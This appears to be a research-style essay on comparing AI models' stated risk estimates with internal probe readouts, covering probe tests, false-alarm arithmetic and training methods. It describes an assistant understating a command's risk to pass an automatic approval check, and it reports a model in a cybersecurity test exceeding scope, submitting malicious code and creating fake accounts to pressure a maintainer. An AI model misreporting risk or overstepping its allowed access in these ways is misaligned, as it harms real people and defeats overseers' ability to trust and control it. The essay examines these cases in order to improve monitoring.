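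The researchers then compared the stated forecasts with a correctness probe, which they describe as a lie detector for reasoning. In those 107 cases, the probe shifted in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Across all removals plus 489 cases in which the researchers inserted a misleading article, the figure was 83.6%.

That description is too strong, because in these cases the stated probability and the readout moved together. The probe supported the model's number, and only the explanation was incomplete. An overseer doesn't need a probe to see the stated forecast change when a question is rerun without an article, and seeing the readout change requires the same rerun. The test therefore does not show that a probe can expose a misleading explanation from a single run.

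Some of the 460 influential removals may be noise. If the model's stated probabilities for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages of three samples has a standard deviation of about 0.08. Many shifts above 0.05 would then happen by chance, and we shouldn't expect the reasoning to explain them. The probe could still track these shifts, because it reads activations that depend on the same sampled text.

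The model states the probability that its own answer is right, so if removing an article changes the answer from one court to another, the probabilities before and after refer to different events. A cleaner version would have the model state the probability that the same fixed answer is right each time.

The model was much more open when the researchers inserted a misleading article. It adopted and cited the false evidence on 81% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

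### What a disagreement can mean

A gap between a stated risk and a readout has at least five possible explanations, each of which calls for a different test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor verbal calibration | Recalibrate the statements on similar past cases | The gap disappears |
| A different question | Reword the question and spell out the event and the time limit | The statement moves towards the readout |
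| A later change of mind | Take readouts at several points up to the answer | The readout moves towards the statement |
| Probe error | Compare both with outcomes, and repeat with a second probe | The statement is right more often, or the probes disagree |
| Concealment | Change the agent's reason to understate the risk, but not the risk | Only the statement moves |

The assistant may answer a different question from the one the overseer meant. For example, it may take "Is this command safe?" to mean "Does it have the right syntax?", or it may assume that someone will make a backup first. The overseer can ask it to describe the event and its assumptions before it gives a number. The overseer can also ask about narrower versions of the event. If the assistant puts the chance of losing any record at 1% but the chance of losing a customer record at 3%, either it misunderstood at least one of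 the questions or its probabilities are incoherent.

A stated risk judgement can differ from an earlier internal readout because the model uncovered a danger, or ruled one out, while reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested how much reasoning affects the answers of a larger 32B version of the forecaster by making it answer immediately. Its confidence on each question closely tracked its confidence after full reasoning (rank correlation 0.90), and the immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions. Reasoning would therefore explain few large gaps between that model's readout and its stated confidence. An agent that looks up a backup policy before answering could change its estimate much more.

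A probe can misestimate the real risk, or it can estimate the real risk correctly but misrepresent what the agent believes. If the agent that never lost in 200 plays of B honestly reported its own estimate of 0.1%, a probe fitted to real outcomes would give a different figure. To accuse an agent of hiding a risk, an overseer needs a readout that tracks what the agent has had reason to believe. The test with two copies trained on different histories is one way to look for such a readout.

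A probe may also track something other than correctness, such as the readiness to commit that Kumaran found in stated confidence. It can also be wrong where the agent is wrong. In multiple-choice tests by Xi and colleagues, the model sometimes picked the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, and the probe gave those answers an average 67% chance of being correct. Comparing the agent's statement with the readout would not reveal such errors.

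**Concealment.** Suppose the assistant learns that the company automatically rejects any command with a stated risk above 1%. If its stated risk for the same command then drops from 3% to 0.5% while the readout stays at 3%, it has probably lowered the number to get approval. A habit of giving low numbers, learned from training text, should produce the same statement whether or not approval depends on it. The overseer should also raise the real danger, for example by removing the backup, to check that the readout changes.

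This result could also arise because the new rule makes the assistant interpret "risk" more narrowly and so answer a different question. Repeating the test with the event stated explicitly would help rule this out. We can't use the forecasting experiments to judge how well a probe detects concealment, because the scoring rule gave the model no reason to hide its confidence.

### False alarms among honest statements

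If agents rarely understate a risk, most flags will be false even with a good check. Suppose 1% of 10,000 statements understate the risk, and the check catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 80 statements correctly and 495 wrongly.

| | Statements | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Understate the risk | 100 | 80 |
| Do not | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, so a flagged statement has about a 14% chance of understating the risk, compared with 1% for all statements. That justifies a closer look but not treating the agent as dishonest, because most flags are wrong and some of the 80 correct ones will come from sincere underestimates. The check misses the other 20 statements that understate the risk.

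For half of its flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag at most about 0.8% of the statements that don't understate the risk. If understatement were one-tenth as common, only 1.6% of the original check's flags would be correct.

A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Suppose follow-up questions confirm 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 72 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so 59% of the remaining flags are correct. Rerunning the same probe with slightly different wording would probably help much less, because whatever caused its errors the first time is likely to cause them again. Evidence from outside the model, such as a trial run of the command on a copy of the database, is more likely to be independent.

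### Statement, readout and action

The agent's behaviour is a third piece of evidence. The agent in the first section's example said B's danger was "about 5%", but it chose B most of the time because it was acting on a much lower estimate. An overseer who knew only its stated estimate and its choices might wrongly conclude that it was reckless.

| Stated risk | Readout | Action | Possible explanation |
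|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Cautious | The agent acts on a risk that it does not report |
| Low | High | Bold | The readout is wrong, or the agent accepts a risk that it does not report |
| High | High | Bold | The agent accepts the risk |
| High | Low | Bold | The agent acts on a lower estimate than it reports |

Actions are ambiguous too, because they depend on the stakes as well as the risk. An agent may act boldly because it estimates the danger as low or because its reward gives the harm too little weight. Experimenters can separate these causes by keeping the risk fixed and changing the size of the loss. They can then alter the activations along the probe's direction, as in the causal study of confidence and abstention, to test whether the action depends on what the probe detects.

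Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured how six language models and 100 people turned a stated risk into a decision. The participants steered a simulated drone through wind and obstacles, assigned levels of urgency to simulated patients, and divided money among three assets. In each task they also rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the most aggressive. For each participant they fitted a curve E(x), the expected category when the rating is 100x, and measured risk attitude by its average height:

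risk attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

The models generally became more cautious as their danger ratings rose, but some were bolder than others at the same rating. Their order from cautious to bold was identical in the medical and financial tasks. In the drone task, Grok 4 moved from the most cautious to the boldest, while the other five kept their order. So if one model stops at a stated danger of 60 and another continues, an overseer can't infer insincerity from that alone. The average covers ratings that a model may never have given, so part of each curve can be extrapolation.

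The drone task shows how easily a stated risk can refer to the wrong question or the wrong moment. At each step, the prompt included a "current risk estimate" from 0 (safe) to 100 (dangerous) and a request for a number called "belief". Sun and colleagues treated the reply as an estimate of the wind and converted it to a scale from −3 to +3. If a model answered 50 to mean moderate danger, they would therefore have recorded an estimate of no wind.

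The researchers analysed a danger rating that the model gave only after each flight, once it had seen a summary of its collisions and remaining battery. A model that flew boldly because it expected no trouble, and then crashed, could give the flight a high danger rating and so look as if it had knowingly taken a risk.

The measure of caution in the drone task is also debatable. It compares the share of up and down moves with the share of moves towards the goal while wind is blowing. The wind pushes the drone sideways, so moving up or down doesn't counter it. A drone also has to move up or down to get round a wall, so more walls could raise both the danger rating and the measured caution. The financial task avoids the timing problem because models gave the rating and the investment decision in the same response. None of the tasks included an internal readout. Nobody can check the calibration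 of the ratings, because they are not probabilities of a defined event.

A more serious conflict between statement and action occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI also reports that no real-world harm resulted.

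In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. During the attacks, it often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

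Several explanations fit these findings. The model may have believed during the attack that nobody real was involved, and concluded otherwise when a direct question drew its attention to the issue. It may have recognised the harm throughout and produced the justification as an excuse. Or the pressure to finish the task may have outweighed a harm it still recognised. A readout taken during the attack could help distinguish these explanations. If a well-tested probe for "this will harm a real person" gave a low score during the attack and a high one when the model answered the question, that would favour the first explanation. A high score at both times would favour the other two.

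### Training the statement to match the readout

If the activations support a better estimate than the model's words, developers could train the model to report it. Xi and colleagues did this with a method that needs the probe only during training:

1. The original model writes 20 answers to each trivia question, each with a stated confidence.
2. The probe scores each answer from the activations just before the model gives it.
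3. The researchers overwrite the stated confidence with the probe's score, including any number mentioned in the reasoning.
4. A second language model rejects examples whose wording no longer fits the number, such as "definitely true" next to 35%.
5. The researchers train a base model from the same family on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

In one example, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated a confidence of 85. The right answer was Glasgow. The probe's score was 66%, so the researchers replaced 85 with 66 and kept the wrong answer.

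After training, the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia and from an average of 0.542 to 0.113 on the three other question sets. The AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.928 on trivia and from 0.715 to 0.783 on the other sets, which rescaling the old statements could not have achieved. When the researchers trained on the rewritten format but kept the original confidence numbers, the ECE on the other sets was still 0.522, so the probe's scores produced most of the gain.

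Training on the share of answers that were correct worked less well, with an ECE of 0.227 on the other sets, even though that share was a more accurate label for each training question. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to report what its activations already encode, but can only memorise differences that the activations don't encode.

The trained model inherits the probe's weaknesses. The probe is good at separating questions the model can answer from those it can't, but poor at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of about 0.65. Neither the probe nor the trained model detects errors the model makes consistently.

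Agreement between the statement and the probe is strong evidence of an honest report only if neither was trained to match the other. Training a model to state the probe's readout makes the statement a copy of that readout, including its errors. Training against a readout can also make it less reliable, because a model can learn to change the readout without changing what the readout was meant to measure. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether teaching a forecaster to state its probe's confidence would sharpen or degrade the signal in the activations.

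Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, use an internal estimate in training without asking the model to state any confidence. They train a separate estimator, a complete language model with an extra output, to predict whether an answer is right. The answering model then earns a reward for correctness minus the squared error of the estimator's prediction:

reward = z − (s − z)²

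Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the estimator's score, and a further term rewards the correct format. A right answer earns 0.99 at a score of 0.9 and 0.64 at a score of 0.4. A wrong answer earns −0.81 and −0.16 respectively at the same scores. The model therefore gets a higher reward when it writes reasoning that makes its mistakes easier to recognise.

The answering model changes as it learns, so an estimator fitted to its earlier answers may not suit its new ones. After each round of training, the researchers therefore freeze the answering model, collect new answers and refit the estimator. Compared with a standard model and a separately trained estimator, this method raised AUROC on familiar kinds of questions by up to 0.043 and lowered the Brier score by up to 0.015.

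Before adding this feedback, Xu and colleagues compared an estimator with a model trained to state its confidence. The estimator's AUROC was higher by 0.161 on familiar questions and by 0.078 on unfamiliar ones. They argue that stated confidence did better in some earlier studies because the estimators were trained for too long. In their test, extended training worsened the estimator's Brier score on unfamiliar questions from 0.184 to 0.258. But because the estimator is a second network that reads the finished answer, its success does not show that the answering model had a better estimate than the one it stated.

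### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the risks that its training labels cover. For example, a probe trained to detect the loss of customer records won't detect that the assistant is about to publish a password. An overseer might learn more from a description of the activations in words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first describes an activation in text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. No person has to supply the right description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method as an advance on earlier tools whose output was hard to interpret.

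A text description of the activation could help explain why the stated risk and the internal readout disagree. If the assistant states a low risk and the description mentions a backup, the assistant may have assumed that any deletion would be reversible. If the description mentions permanent deletion and the need for approval, it is more plausible that the assistant is concealing the risk. But accurate reconstruction shows only that the second model can recover the activation from the words, and that model may not interpret them as a human reader would. A description such as "a dangerous command" also doesn't give a probability. An overseer would have to test these descriptions against known cases, as with a probe.

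In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that monitors that inspect activations directly are becoming more urgent for Anthropic, partly because a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative as it does more of its problem-solving internally. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
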